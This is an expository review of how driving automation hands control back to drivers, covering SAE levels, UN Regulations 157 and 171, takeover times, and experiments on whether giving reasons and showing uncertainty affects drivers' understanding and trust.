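# Telling drivers why automation hands back control and how uncertain it is

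## How a car hands back control and what the driver then needs

A driving automation system is the set of sensors, computers and controls that steers, brakes and accelerates a car over a sustained stretch of road. Most such systems work only on some roads and in some conditions, so a person has to drive the rest. The system signals that person to resume control with a takeover request, which at its simplest is an alarm such as a tone, a flashing symbol or a vibrating seat. Since the early 2010s, researchers have also tried telling drivers the reason for the request and continuously showing them how uncertain the automation is. How much either kind of information can help depends on who was watching the road before the alarm and how much the driver must work out in the few seconds after it.

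### Who is driving at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE. It sets out six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation), and defines them by the roles the design expects the person and the machine to play. Someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is therefore negligent but still the driver. The level applies to whichever feature is running, and a single car may offer features at several levels.

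At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road. Under UN Regulation 171, which governs these systems, the driver remains responsible. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car also watches the road. According to *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023), the driver at this level is temporarily free of all driving duties but must resume control within a reasonable time when the system can no longer continue. Levels 4 and 5 do not depend on anyone taking over. The takeover request therefore matters most at Level 3, where the driver may legitimately be looking away from the road when it comes.

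Every feature below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language glossary, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A car has to hand over control when it is about to leave its domain, and an internal fault can also force a handover within the domain.

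The law in this area is still changing. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The new UN texts still recognise a "fallback user", a person in reserve, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, a comparison of legal terms across countries. China's national definition of that role covers someone who can respond to a request or to an evident vehicle failure, so the duty there can arise without an alarm.

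### One request, from alarm to steady driving

For example, a Level 3 car might be travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film. The speed is realistic because an amendment to UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, raised the maximum to 130 km/h from January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021). A broken-down car blocks the lane ahead, and the automation cannot handle it. The system issues a takeover request 7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. This interval is called the time budget. At 120 km/h, the car covers 33.3 metres per second, or about 233 metres in 7 seconds.

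When the car asks the driver to take over, a film playing on its display stops at once, because Regulation 157 (in the copy hosted by the industry service MarkLines) requires the car to suspend any display the driver was using for other activities. The automation keeps driving for the moment and may begin to slow down. The driver turns from the film, puts hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, looks at the road, and deliberately moves the controls for the first time. The time from the request to that movement is called the takeover time. *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report from the international standards body ISO, describes the process up to the point where the vehicle is fully stabilised. Regulation 157 also requires the car to be able to stop by itself if the driver never responds.

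Hands on the wheel are a poor sign that someone is driving, so Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) count only conscious input in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles. Researchers generally detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Two studies they cite found that the time drivers need to get physically ready changes little from one situation to another, perhaps because getting ready is close to a reflex. If that is right, most of the variation in how long drivers take comes from working out what to do.

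### How long drivers take and how long they get

Takeover times vary widely. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues draw on, covered 520 cases and found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, the manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Much of the research uses driving simulators, so the gap between the two sets of results is a reason for caution. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but some take far longer, so a time budget that suits the average driver can leave slow drivers with almost no time.

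A 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues used the same speed and time budget as the example above. Mean takeover times ranged from 2.41 seconds, for older drivers with no other task in light traffic, to 3.70 seconds, for young drivers holding a phone conversation in medium traffic. The table shows what such times imply for a driver who cannot change lanes and has to brake to a standstill, assuming the car holds its speed until the driver's first input.

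| Takeover time | Road already used | Road left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.41 s (fastest group mean) | 80 m | 153 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 3.70 s (slowest group mean) | 123 m | 110 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 4.90 s (one standard deviation above the mean for young drivers on the phone in dense traffic) | 163 m | 70 m | 7.9 m/s² |

The last figure is near the limit of what a car can do on a dry road.

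Seven seconds is a common time budget, but Liang and colleagues doubt that it is enough. Gold and colleagues tested it in 2013 and found that drivers had a weak grasp of the situation. Eriksson and Stanton judged that it might not suit most drivers in real takeovers. Recommendations in the eleven studies that the review tabulates range from 5 to 15 seconds, but they should carry less weight than their number suggests. They partly reflect the limits of the testing, since in eight of the studies the recommended budget is the longest one that the experimenters tried, or longer.

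Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. From ten of those studies, they derive an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, but this estimate has the same weakness. More time is not always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. According to the review, outcomes should improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then decline slowly, but this curve has not yet been quantified.

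A long takeover time is not necessarily bad, because drivers who are given more time may well use it to look before they act. When Wu and colleagues (2024) lengthened the time budget from 3 to 11 seconds, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds.

### What the driver has to work out

The driver lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. They mostly describe it with a model Mica Endsley published in 1995, which has three levels: perceiving what is around the car, understanding it, and anticipating what happens next.

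Suppose a driver looks up from a film to take back control of the car. Perception is seeing a shape in the lane ahead and a van in the door mirror. Understanding is recognising that the shape is a stationary car and that the van is in the only lane that offers a way out. Anticipation is working out that the van will be past in two seconds while the obstacle is still five seconds away, so the lane will open in time. A driver who has only perceived the obstacle may swerve into the van. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues based the takeover in their simulator study on this problem, with a stopped vehicle ahead and another one passing. They also note that the three levels need not follow one another in strict order.

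### Trust, and how much of it is appropriate

Drivers who have glanced at the road more often know more about the scene when the alarm sounds, and trust influences how often they glance. Most researchers use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Walker and colleagues point out that this attitude influences whether people rely on automation but does not determine it, because workload and time pressure matter too. They also object to studies that treat the highest possible trust as the goal. A driver who trusts the car beyond its abilities will misuse it, and one who trusts it too little will leave a useful system switched off.

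Lee and See named three properties of appropriate trust. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the system matches what the system can do. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in that ability. If a car copes well in clear air and badly in thick fog, but the driver's trust drops only from 90% to 85%, resolution is poor. Such a driver can be about right on average while trusting the car too much in fog and too little in clear air. Specificity is how well trust distinguishes between parts of the system. For example, a driver might trust the lane keeping but doubt the detection of stationary objects.

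Drivers develop this kind of trust by seeing the car in many different situations, and they learn little from driving a thousand kilometres on the same easy motorway. Conditional automation makes the learning harder, because a driver who is watching a film does not see how the car performs.

### What the experiments measure

The study by Kunze and colleagues is a convenient guide to the common measures because it uses nearly all of them. Thirty-four people did a visual search task on a tablet during 20 minutes of simulated automated motorway driving at 70 mph. Each had to take over once, with 7 seconds to do so. The experimenters measured takeover time up to the driver's first change in steering, brake or accelerator.

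Response speed is a poor measure of safety, so they also recorded the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. A car doing 120 km/h that is 60 metres behind a lorry doing 84 km/h closes at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, so its time to collision is 6 seconds. If the lorry is standing still, the time falls to 1.8 seconds. The minimum is the lowest value during the takeover and shows how close the car came to a collision. It can make a bad takeover look good, because a driver who stamps on the brake may keep a comfortable margin in front while frightening the passengers. Maximum acceleration, both lengthwise and sideways, helps identify such takeovers because harsh braking and violent swerves both increase it.

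To test situation awareness, experimenters freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the driver what is happening around the car. Freezing the simulation during the takeover would have ruined it, so Kunze and colleagues did so about halfway through the drive, in a scene that resembled the later emergency but had no stopped vehicle. The answers therefore describe what drivers knew some minutes before the emergency. After the drive, the researchers measured workload with a questionnaire adapted from NASA's Task Load Index, which asks about factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

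Kunze and colleagues measured trust by asking drivers at intervals during the drive to what percentage they currently trusted the system to drive safely. They chose a single question because it interrupts people less than a long scale. Walker and colleagues would accept such ratings only where there is no alternative, and recommend combining different kinds of measure, such as questionnaires and eye tracking. Kunze and colleagues did record where their drivers looked. Also, a rating of "70% trust" is not a probability that can be compared with the car's failure rate. If ratings fall as fog thickens, that shows resolution, but to show calibration the experimenters would also need to know how far the car's ability fell.

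### A reason at the request, a display throughout the drive

An early SAE summary, *automated driving*, defines the request to intervene as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The definition doesn't mention the cause of the request. A reason tells the driver that cause, such as roadworks or a failed sensor. The driver gets it once, around the time of the request, and if it comes with the alarm, the driver has to take it in and use it within the time budget. It most obviously helps at the level of understanding, since a driver who knows that a stationary car set off the alarm knows what to look for. But reading or hearing the reason takes up some of the time it is meant to save.

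An uncertainty display runs for the whole drive and shows the uncertainty in the system's inputs, its interpretation of the scene or its ability to keep driving. Kunze and colleagues showed it as a heartbeat that quickened as visibility fell. They expected the display to help before any takeover request, because drivers would trust the car less in bad conditions, look up more often and already know part of the scene when the alarm sounded. However, the display needs the driver's attention throughout every journey, including those on which the car never requests a takeover.

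## What counts as a reason for a takeover request

A reason states the condition that made the car issue the takeover request, such as "front camera blocked". "Take over now" is an instruction, and a driver who hears it still has to find out what went wrong. Reasons and instructions are easy to confuse because one message often serves several purposes.

Suppose again that a broken-down car is blocking the lane. The table shows what the automation could tell the driver.

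| Message | Example | What the driver still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A repeated tone | What has happened and what to do |
| Instruction | "Steer left" | Why, and whether the left lane is still clear |
| Location of a hazard | A light low on the windscreen, straight ahead | What is there |
| Who has control | "Automation still driving" | Why that is about to change |
| Reason | "Broken-down car in your lane" | Which way out is open |

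Here the location and the reason refer to the same object, but they don't always. In thick fog, the automation may hand over control because its sensors no longer reach far enough, while the nearest danger is a lorry drifting in from the right. A light on the right would help the driver avoid the lorry but wouldn't show why the alarm sounded.

A description of what the car is doing isn't a reason either. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that contrasts "obstacle ahead", which explains why something is happening, with "the car is braking", which only describes it. One spoken message in the paper's own driver study combined an observation, a guess and an instruction with a deadline. It warned of an "erratic red car ahead with three lane changes in the last 10 seconds", added that the other driver might be ill or drunk, and told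 the listener to take over before a construction zone. The message leaves unclear whether the car is handing over because of the red car, the construction zone or both.

### Several causes, unknown causes and chains of causes

To decide whether a condition caused a takeover request, it is better to ask whether it was enough to trigger the request than whether the car would have kept driving without it. The second test works for the broken-down car but fails when two conditions would each have been enough. Suppose fog lies over a stretch of road without lane markings, and the automation can't handle either condition. Clearing the fog alone would not prevent the request, and neither would adding lane markings alone, so by the second test neither condition caused it. But each was enough to trigger the request, so a message giving either as the reason would be true. The fog is more useful to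 mention because it affects how fast the driver should go.

Sometimes the reason for a takeover request is a combination of conditions. The automation might handle light rain or worn lane markings separately but lose track of the lane when both occur. A driver who is told only about the rain may be puzzled the next day, when the same car copes with heavier rain on a road with fresh markings.

A car may also be unable to identify the cause. If the camera detects an object ahead and the radar does not, the software may be unable to tell which is right. "Sensors disagree" is still a reason, because the disagreement triggered the request. "System error" barely qualifies, since it would fit almost any fault. If the software can determine nothing more specific, "cause unknown" is better than a guess, because a driver wrongly told to expect roadworks will look for cones and may miss the tyre lying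 in the road.

The automation can also be mistaken, so the reason it gives is only as reliable as its detection. If a radar reflection from a bridge triggers the request, "obstacle ahead" is false, even though it accurately reports what the software acted on. "Possible obstacle ahead" would be true.

The last difficulty is that causes come in chains. A road crew paints over the old lane markings, the camera loses the lane, the software can no longer place the car within it, and the alarm sounds. "Roadworks" and "lane markings lost" are both correct reasons, but "roadworks" is more useful because it prepares the driver for narrow lanes, a lower speed limit and people on foot. However, the car may have evidence only for the lost markings, since a camera can detect that they are missing without establishing whether the cause is roadworks, snow or worn paint. A sensible rule is to give the earliest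 cause that the car has evidence for and the driver can use. The message about the red car goes back further than this. The software could have counted the lane changes, but blaming illness or drink would be speculation, and the right response is to keep clear of that car either way.

### Which causes are worth knowing

Two questions help to sort the causes: whether the driver can see the cause, and whether knowing it changes what the driver should do.

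| Cause | Can the driver see it? | Does knowing it change what to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Yes, once close enough | Yes: slow down and expect narrow or closed lanes |
| Fog or heavy rain | Yes | Yes, but the view alone may be prompt enough |
| Ice | Often not | Yes: brake and steer gently |
| Missing lane markings | Yes | A little: follow the road edge |
| End of the mapped road | No | Little: drive on normally |
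| Blocked or failed sensor | Rarely | Little at the time, but it may need cleaning or repair |
| Fault in the automation only | No | Little at the time |
| Fault in the brakes or a tyre | Often not | Yes: avoid sudden inputs and stop soon |

Internal faults take up two rows because only some of them still affect the car after the driver takes over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) likewise separates a severe failure of the lane-keeping system, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, from a severe vehicle failure, such as failing brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A vehicle failure of this kind would also impair manual driving.

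A reason helps most when the driver cannot see the cause and the cause affects the right response. Someone who looks up at an apparently clear road, unaware that a tyre is losing pressure, may brake hard at the wrong moment. With roadworks, the reason mainly saves the driver some searching for the cause. Telling the driver that the mapped road is ending is also useful, because it shows that there is no emergency. With only an alarm, the same driver might search an empty motorway for a hazard that does not exist, or brake unnecessarily. A later section discusses experiments that test whether drivers actually choose better when given a reason.

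The earlier a takeover request comes, the more often the driver must learn its cause from the car. Roadworks that are obvious from 100 metres away may be invisible from a kilometre, a distance a car covers in 30 seconds at 120 km/h.

The driver's own actions can trigger a takeover request. Under Regulation 157, the car must issue a request when the driver unbuckles the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second. Switching on the indicator also triggers a request if the input is firm enough to look intentional. The road may be clear in all these cases, so giving the reason would spare the driver from searching for danger. The regulation allows the later, more insistent stage of the seat-belt reminder to replace the acoustic part of the request, so a driver who recognises the sound will know the reason.

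### How a car could work out the reason

For many takeover requests, the car already has the information it needs to give a reason. Regulation 157 lists the conditions that must hold before a driver can switch the automation on, including that the driver is buckled in and available, the system has passed its self-check, and the weather and road allow the system to operate. If any condition stops holding, the car must normally issue a takeover request. The failed condition is the reason, and the car would need only a table that pairs each condition with a phrase or symbol to display it.

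Some of the information for the checks comes from fault flags, which components set when something has gone wrong, such as dirt on a camera. Flags make the immediate cause easy to identify, but one loose power connection can set off flags in every sensor it feeds, and the software must then trace them back to the connection. Maps can supply other causes long in advance. If the mapped section ends in 2 kilometres, the software in a car doing 120 km/h has a minute's notice and can identify exactly why the car will have to hand over.

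Monitoring of the operational design domain covers conditions that change during the drive. The software compares measurements, such as the sensors' current detection range, with the limits of the domain. Sensor range also limits how early the software can detect a reason for a takeover request. For a car approved to drive itself at up to 120 km/h, Regulation 157 requires a forward detection range of at least 130 metres, or 3.9 seconds of driving at that speed. A car that only just met this minimum would not detect a stationary vehicle 7 seconds ahead, so it would need to receive that information from a traffic service or another car.

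Fixed checks work poorly for the behaviour of other road users, because no component sets a flag when the driver in front begins to weave. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes an architecture that combines three established artificial intelligence techniques to predict such situations and describe them in words.

The first is automated planning, which searches for sequences of actions that lead to a goal. The planner uses a simplified model of the world, made up of features, such as the car's position and speed, and actions, such as accelerating or changing lanes. It simulates what would follow from the driving software's latest decision. If the simulation ends in a situation the car cannot reliably handle, the planner looks for an alternative, which may make the handover unnecessary.

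The architecture uses description logic to judge whether a simulated situation is dangerous. Description logic is a family of formal languages for defining concepts and reasoning about how they relate. The definitions form an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things such as vehicles, lanes and construction zones. Queries that use these terms describe dangerous patterns over time, such as a vehicle ahead changing lanes repeatedly when the road is about to narrow. The software runs the queries on the sequence of possible future states, determines how critical the planned route is from the number and severity of the matches, and sends the result to the planner.

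A matching query is already close to a reason, because it consists of concepts people use to talk about traffic. Natural language generation turns it into a sentence by selecting the content, planning the sentence and choosing the words. Wiehr and colleagues expect that developers will not have example messages for every situation and that a long message could overload the driver. They therefore propose training methods that need fewer labelled examples and an automatic check on how much information a message contains. Another component would adapt the message to the person, for instance by distinguishing novices from experienced users.

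For the red car, the planner would simulate continuing to drive behind it. A query would match the weaving near the construction zone, and the planner would look for another option, such as dropping back. If no option was good enough, the automated car would request a takeover and build its message from the matching query.

The strength of this design is that the same logic can both trigger the request and supply the reason. A separate program that composed explanations afterwards could give a plausible but wrong reason. The weakness is that the system can explain only the dangers for which someone has written a query, and if the camera misses the red car, no query will match.

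It is also still mostly a proposal. In their 2021 driver study, Wiehr and colleagues used mock-up scenes with messages prepared in advance, so the results show how people react to reasons, not whether a car can generate them. They write that traffic data can reveal roadworks and traffic jams in advance, and that cars could warn one another about an erratic driver if enough owners agreed to share data. But they acknowledge that no system can realistically foresee, 30 seconds ahead, that someone nearby will run a red light. The situations that develop fastest therefore leave the least time for explanation and need a different, shorter kind of message.

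### What the rules require

Under Regulation 157, a car must tell the driver when to take over, but it usually doesn't have to explain why. The request must include a picture of hands and a steering control, and the manufacturer may add explanatory text or warning symbols. The car must also give at least a visual signal of any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, but it need not mention fog, roadworks or the end of the mapped road.

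Yet the car has to store a reason for every request. The regulation requires a data recorder that logs which of eight causes applied:

- a planned event, such as reaching a motorway exit
- an unplanned event
- a driver who is unavailable
- a driver who is out of the seat or unbuckled
- a system failure
- braking by the driver
- use of the accelerator by the driver
- use of the indicator by the driver

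These categories would be too coarse for a display, since roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry all count as unplanned events. But every car approved under these rules records at least a rough reason, and the maker decides whether the driver learns it. A Level 3 car can comply whether it shows only the hands and wheel or also adds "roadworks ahead".

The rules for partial automation require more information about the system's limits. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), the car must tell the driver when it detects that it has reached a system boundary, meaning a limit of the conditions the maker designed it for. If it identifies an approaching boundary, it must also announce this with appropriate lead time. If a fault disables only some features, the car must show which ones still work or which ones don't.

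Even so, Regulation 171 does not expressly require the car to tell the driver which boundary is involved. Once the car has reached a boundary, changing the displayed status from "active" to "stand-by" can be enough. Manufacturers must explain the boundaries and what the messages mean in free material, such as videos or web pages, so a driver who has studied it may be able to work out the cause. If the system cannot detect a boundary, the driver gets no warning or reason when the car crosses it. Manufacturers must document any such boundary and justify why failing to detect it is safe.

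Both regulations are still changing. A first series of amendments to Regulation 171 took effect on 26 September 2025, according to the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport's *Sistema di assistenza al controllo del conducente (DCAS)* (2025). A UN working party has since approved a draft of the second series, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, and a proposal from May 2026 would revise the paragraph on detecting boundaries.

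At Level 3, the larger change is the new regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries party to the agreement object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new regulation. Regulation 157 would then no longer require those cars to show the hands-and-wheel picture or record the eight causes.

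One proposed note on the new regulation covers continuously presenting information that enables a person to take over. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the note's examples as ambient lighting, indicator lamps and a change in dashboard colour. Lighting and colour work well for showing who has control, but they could convey the reason for a takeover request only through a code that drivers had already learned.

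### What design guidance recommends

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, goes further than the UN rules. In its review *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 96 papers and made ten recommendations. The US Department of Transportation helped fund the work, but the recommendations are the researchers' own, not federal policy.

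Four of the ten concern the content of messages, and they make much the same distinctions as the definition at the start of this section. Cars should show the system's status continuously. Alerts should direct the driver to the source of danger or give some information about the traffic. The system should provide feedback about takeover requests or failures, for example by giving the reason for the request. It should also support the driver's decision with information about the surroundings and the required action. A car that follows all four would give a reason as well as an instruction and a location.

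This is harder to carry out because the review also recommends standard symbols over text, with text reserved for explaining unfamiliar symbols, preferably when time is not critical. Drivers know the roadworks symbol from road signs, but there is no familiar symbol for a disagreement between radar and camera, so the car would have to explain it in words, possibly with only seconds to spare.

Mehrotra and colleagues' review of 96 papers offers limited evidence for recommending that alerts include a reason. It cites studies in which drivers generally preferred such alerts, but this preference does not show that the reasons improved their driving. The review also reports better situation awareness from a group of measures that includes giving reasons, the system's confidence and the consequences of not responding, but it does not separate their effects. Guidelines advise that, after a sensor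 failure, the car should display the consequences and the steps the driver must take, but only about 2% of the interfaces in the review did so.

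## What a reason does to understanding and trust

Arguments for giving drivers reasons usually start from trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) argue that a reason makes the driver less uncertain about what the car will do, and therefore more trusting. They borrow the idea from a theory about how strangers get to know each other. Whether it holds for cars depends on what the experimenter measures, because drivers can feel they understand a system when they don't, and can trust it more without good grounds.

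| Outcome | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | The driver agrees with "I understood why I had to take over" |
| Tested understanding | The driver correctly predicts whether the car will cope with the next roadworks |
| Level of trust | The driver's trust rating rises or falls |
| Trust calibration | The rating is low where the car copes badly and high where it copes well |

Understanding and trust can move in opposite directions. When a driver learns that the car hands over at every set of roadworks, their score on tests of understanding and their calibration should improve while their trust falls, at least on roads with roadworks.

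### Reasons given after the takeover

Körber, Prasch and Bengler tested the claim directly in 2018. Forty people drove a simulator with conditional automation and had to take over three times, for causes that varied in how obvious they were. Half received an explanation after each takeover request, and the rest received none. Everyone rated their trust before and after each takeover, and their acceptance of the system before and after the whole drive.

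People who received explanations felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. The result for the reasons is almost automatic, since someone who has just heard a reason will naturally report knowing it. The rating for the system as a whole is more interesting, but it still reflects how well people feel they understand. A driver could give the highest rating and then wrongly predict what the car will do at the next roadworks.

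Trust did not rise in either group. Drivers who received no explanations reported steady trust through all three takeovers, which is reassuring because the experimenters had been concerned that repeated requests could undermine it. Among drivers who received explanations, trust fell after the takeover for roadworks. Acceptance stayed equally high in both groups throughout.

That single fall is weak evidence. Showing that the groups differ would require testing the difference between them directly, not just finding a drop in one and no detectable drop in the other. The study also made six before-and-after comparisons, three for each group. Even if nothing had really changed, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one apparent change about 26% of the time, unless the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons.

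The overall conclusion that explanations had no effect on trust also calls for caution. In a simple comparison, two groups of 20 can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so a large increase in trust is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Timing may also matter. In a simulator experiment by Du and colleagues with 32 people, explanations given before the car acted were associated with higher trust, although that car drove itself throughout and never requested a takeover.

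### Why a reason might lower trust

If the fall in trust after the roadworks was real, the simplest explanation is that the reason revealed a limitation of the automation. Drivers who hear no reason can suppose that something unusual caused the handover, but "roadworks" tells them that the car handed back control for a routine part of motorway driving that most people get through without much thought.

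A reason also helps drivers predict when the car will hand back control again. If the car gives roadworks as the reason, the driver can expect another takeover at the next roadworks, whereas an unexplained takeover gives little basis for predicting the next one. The reason may also lead the driver to ask why the car didn't detect the roadworks sooner.

Whether a fall in trust is good depends on its cause. A driver who has learned that the car can't handle roadworks should trust it less there and about as much as before on an open road. Annoyance at the late notice might lower trust everywhere. A single overall rating can't separate the two, so an experimenter would have to ask about trust at roadworks and on an open motorway separately. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the extent to which trust differs in this way.

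Even if a driver's trust falls only for roadworks, it could fall too far. The car detected that it couldn't continue and requested a takeover, as it should. A driver could reasonably trust it less to drive through roadworks but more to detect them.

### Feeling informed and knowing more

How well drivers feel they understand a situation can differ from how well they do on a test. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information at a takeover with a baseline that presented none. Each of the 225 people in this online study saw only one version. Information improved their subjective ratings, but abstract information did not improve their situation awareness on an objective test.

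Only about 25 people saw each version, and they watched a monitor with no car to control. The test also covered only one kind of understanding. A driver may know why the car is handing over control but not where the nearest van is, or know where every vehicle is but not what the automation can do. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat drivers' reports of feeling well informed as evidence that they were well informed.

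Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a similar split between opinion and behaviour. In the last of four experiments, the car displayed the reason for the takeover and the limit the system had reached. Compared with a generic display, this raised ratings of perceived safety, usability and satisfaction and made people more willing to use the system, but their takeover performance did not change. Because the display combined two kinds of information, the better ratings can't be attributed to the reason alone.

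Higher satisfaction is a benefit, and drivers who find takeovers less unpleasant may be more willing to use a helpful system. The rise in perceived safety is harder to count as a benefit if drivers feel safer but drive no better, unless they had been too nervous to begin with.

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports only partial support for the idea that explanations designed around situation awareness improve situational trust, meaning trust in the car in the current circumstances.

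### "Why" against "how"

The contrast between "obstacle ahead" and "the car is braking", which Wiehr and colleagues use to separate explanations from descriptions, goes back to an experiment on automatic braking. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre simulated course through towns, suburbs and a highway. The students did the driving, but the car braked by itself when something like debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, a voice gave one of three messages or, for a quarter of the students, no message at all:

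- "Car is braking" (how)
- "Obstacle ahead" (why)
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both)

None of these drivers received a takeover request. They were already watching the road with their hands on the wheel, and the car was about to act for them, so they needed far less from a message than a driver looking up from a film would.

The score that Koo and colleagues described as trust is better described as approval of the car, although people often cite the experiment as evidence that "why" messages raise trust. The researchers built the score from ratings of how well four adjectives fitted the car: intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. Only "reliable" is close to trust, and "dominant" could be a complaint. Students who heard why the car was braking gave it an average total of 24.3 out of 40, against 21.4 for the others, a moderate difference of a little over half a standard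 deviation.

The full message, with both "how" and "why", produced the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Negative feelings scored about 15.6 out of 30 in that group, compared with 11.8 among those who heard only "obstacle ahead". The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper indicates. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but the test result printed beside it corresponds to about 0.02.

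Students who heard both parts, the message people liked least, drove best on one measure. They ran over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "car is braking". Koo and colleagues suggest that this "how" message made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became careless even about steering, which they were still doing themselves.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrow. Of six driving measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, only road-edge excursions showed a significant effect. "Obstacle ahead" on its own made no difference compared with silence. The paper's summary that "why" messages improve driving is true only in comparison with "car is braking", which seems to have made driving worse.

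### When the car overrides the driver

Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving to Support Driver Understanding*, made the same comparison in a situation that is almost the reverse of a takeover request. They studied a car that can block the driver's input or take control away, for instance in immediate danger. After such an intervention in a simulator, 46 people saw different text messages. Some messages explained why the car had intervened. Others covered "how", which here meant who now had control, whereas Koo and colleagues had used the term for the car's own action.

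Texts that gave the reason for handing back control improved drivers' understanding, increased their trust and made their reliance on the automation more appropriate. Appropriate reliance matters most for calibration because it concerns whether drivers rely on the car when they should.

However, people's opinion of the car's behaviour depended mainly on the driving scenario, and the texts had only a minor influence. This fits an earlier simulator study with 18 people, in which Dixon, Schneider and Usai found that drivers reacted more negatively when the car blocked their input than when it took control away. They were also more positive about interventions in safety-critical situations. A sentence on a display seems unlikely to make up for an intervention the driver thinks was unnecessary.

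Dixon and colleagues found that reasons raised trust, while Körber, Prasch and Bengler did not, even though both teams gave the reasons after the event. The results may differ because Körber's team compared a reason with no explanation, while Dixon's team compared it with a text about who had control. If that kind of text puzzles or irritates drivers, a reason could raise trust more than the text does without raising it more than no explanation would. Drivers may also have more need of a reason when the car overrides them. If the car stops them from steering left, they will want to know why, and "vehicle in your blind spot" would tell them.

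### The wording around the reason

A message can give the driver a reason along with a promise or a threat. In *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave 31 drivers four messages for an accident on a simulated highway. Two mentioned the accident and two did not. Within each pair, one promised fewer collisions if the driver slowed down, and the other warned of more if the driver didn't.

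Drivers judged each message on six scales, such as foolish to wise and unconvincing to convincing. Mentioning the accident raised the average judgement by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, but threatening wording lowered it by 0.56. On these figures, drivers rated a threatening message that gave a reason no higher than an encouraging one that gave no reason. Threatening wording also left drivers more irritated and annoyed, by 0.52 points on a five-point scale.

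None of this measures trust in the car. Drivers can find a message sensible and still doubt the car, so Zhang and colleagues go beyond their data when they suggest that their findings could help calibrate trust.

Drivers in the study also took control 0.88 seconds sooner when the message mentioned the accident. Without that reason, they typically took about 2.5 seconds. But an experimenter pressed the brake only when the message gave no reason, to imitate a car slowing down by itself. Drivers whose car is already braking have less cause to hurry, which could explain some or all of the difference. Everyone in the study was also between 21 and 26 and had no other task during the drive, so the result is weak evidence about how a driver absorbed in a film would respond.

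### Trust also recovers without a reason

Trust changes even when drivers are given no reasons, and any experiment on reasons has to allow for this. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 people eight times per drive how much they trusted a conditionally automated car at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. The drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet and received no information about the system's limits.

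Average trust fell from 5.72 on a sunny drive to 3.77 on a second drive with heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and money at stake. The share of time drivers spent looking at the videos also fell, from 42% to 27%. They could see the rain and feel the swerves, so they needed no message to become more careful. All of them did the sunny drive first, but the experimenters expected trust to grow with practice, so the order probably didn't cause the fall.

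On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half the drivers experienced this early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers followed recovery in detail in the early group, where trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended and later recovered fully.

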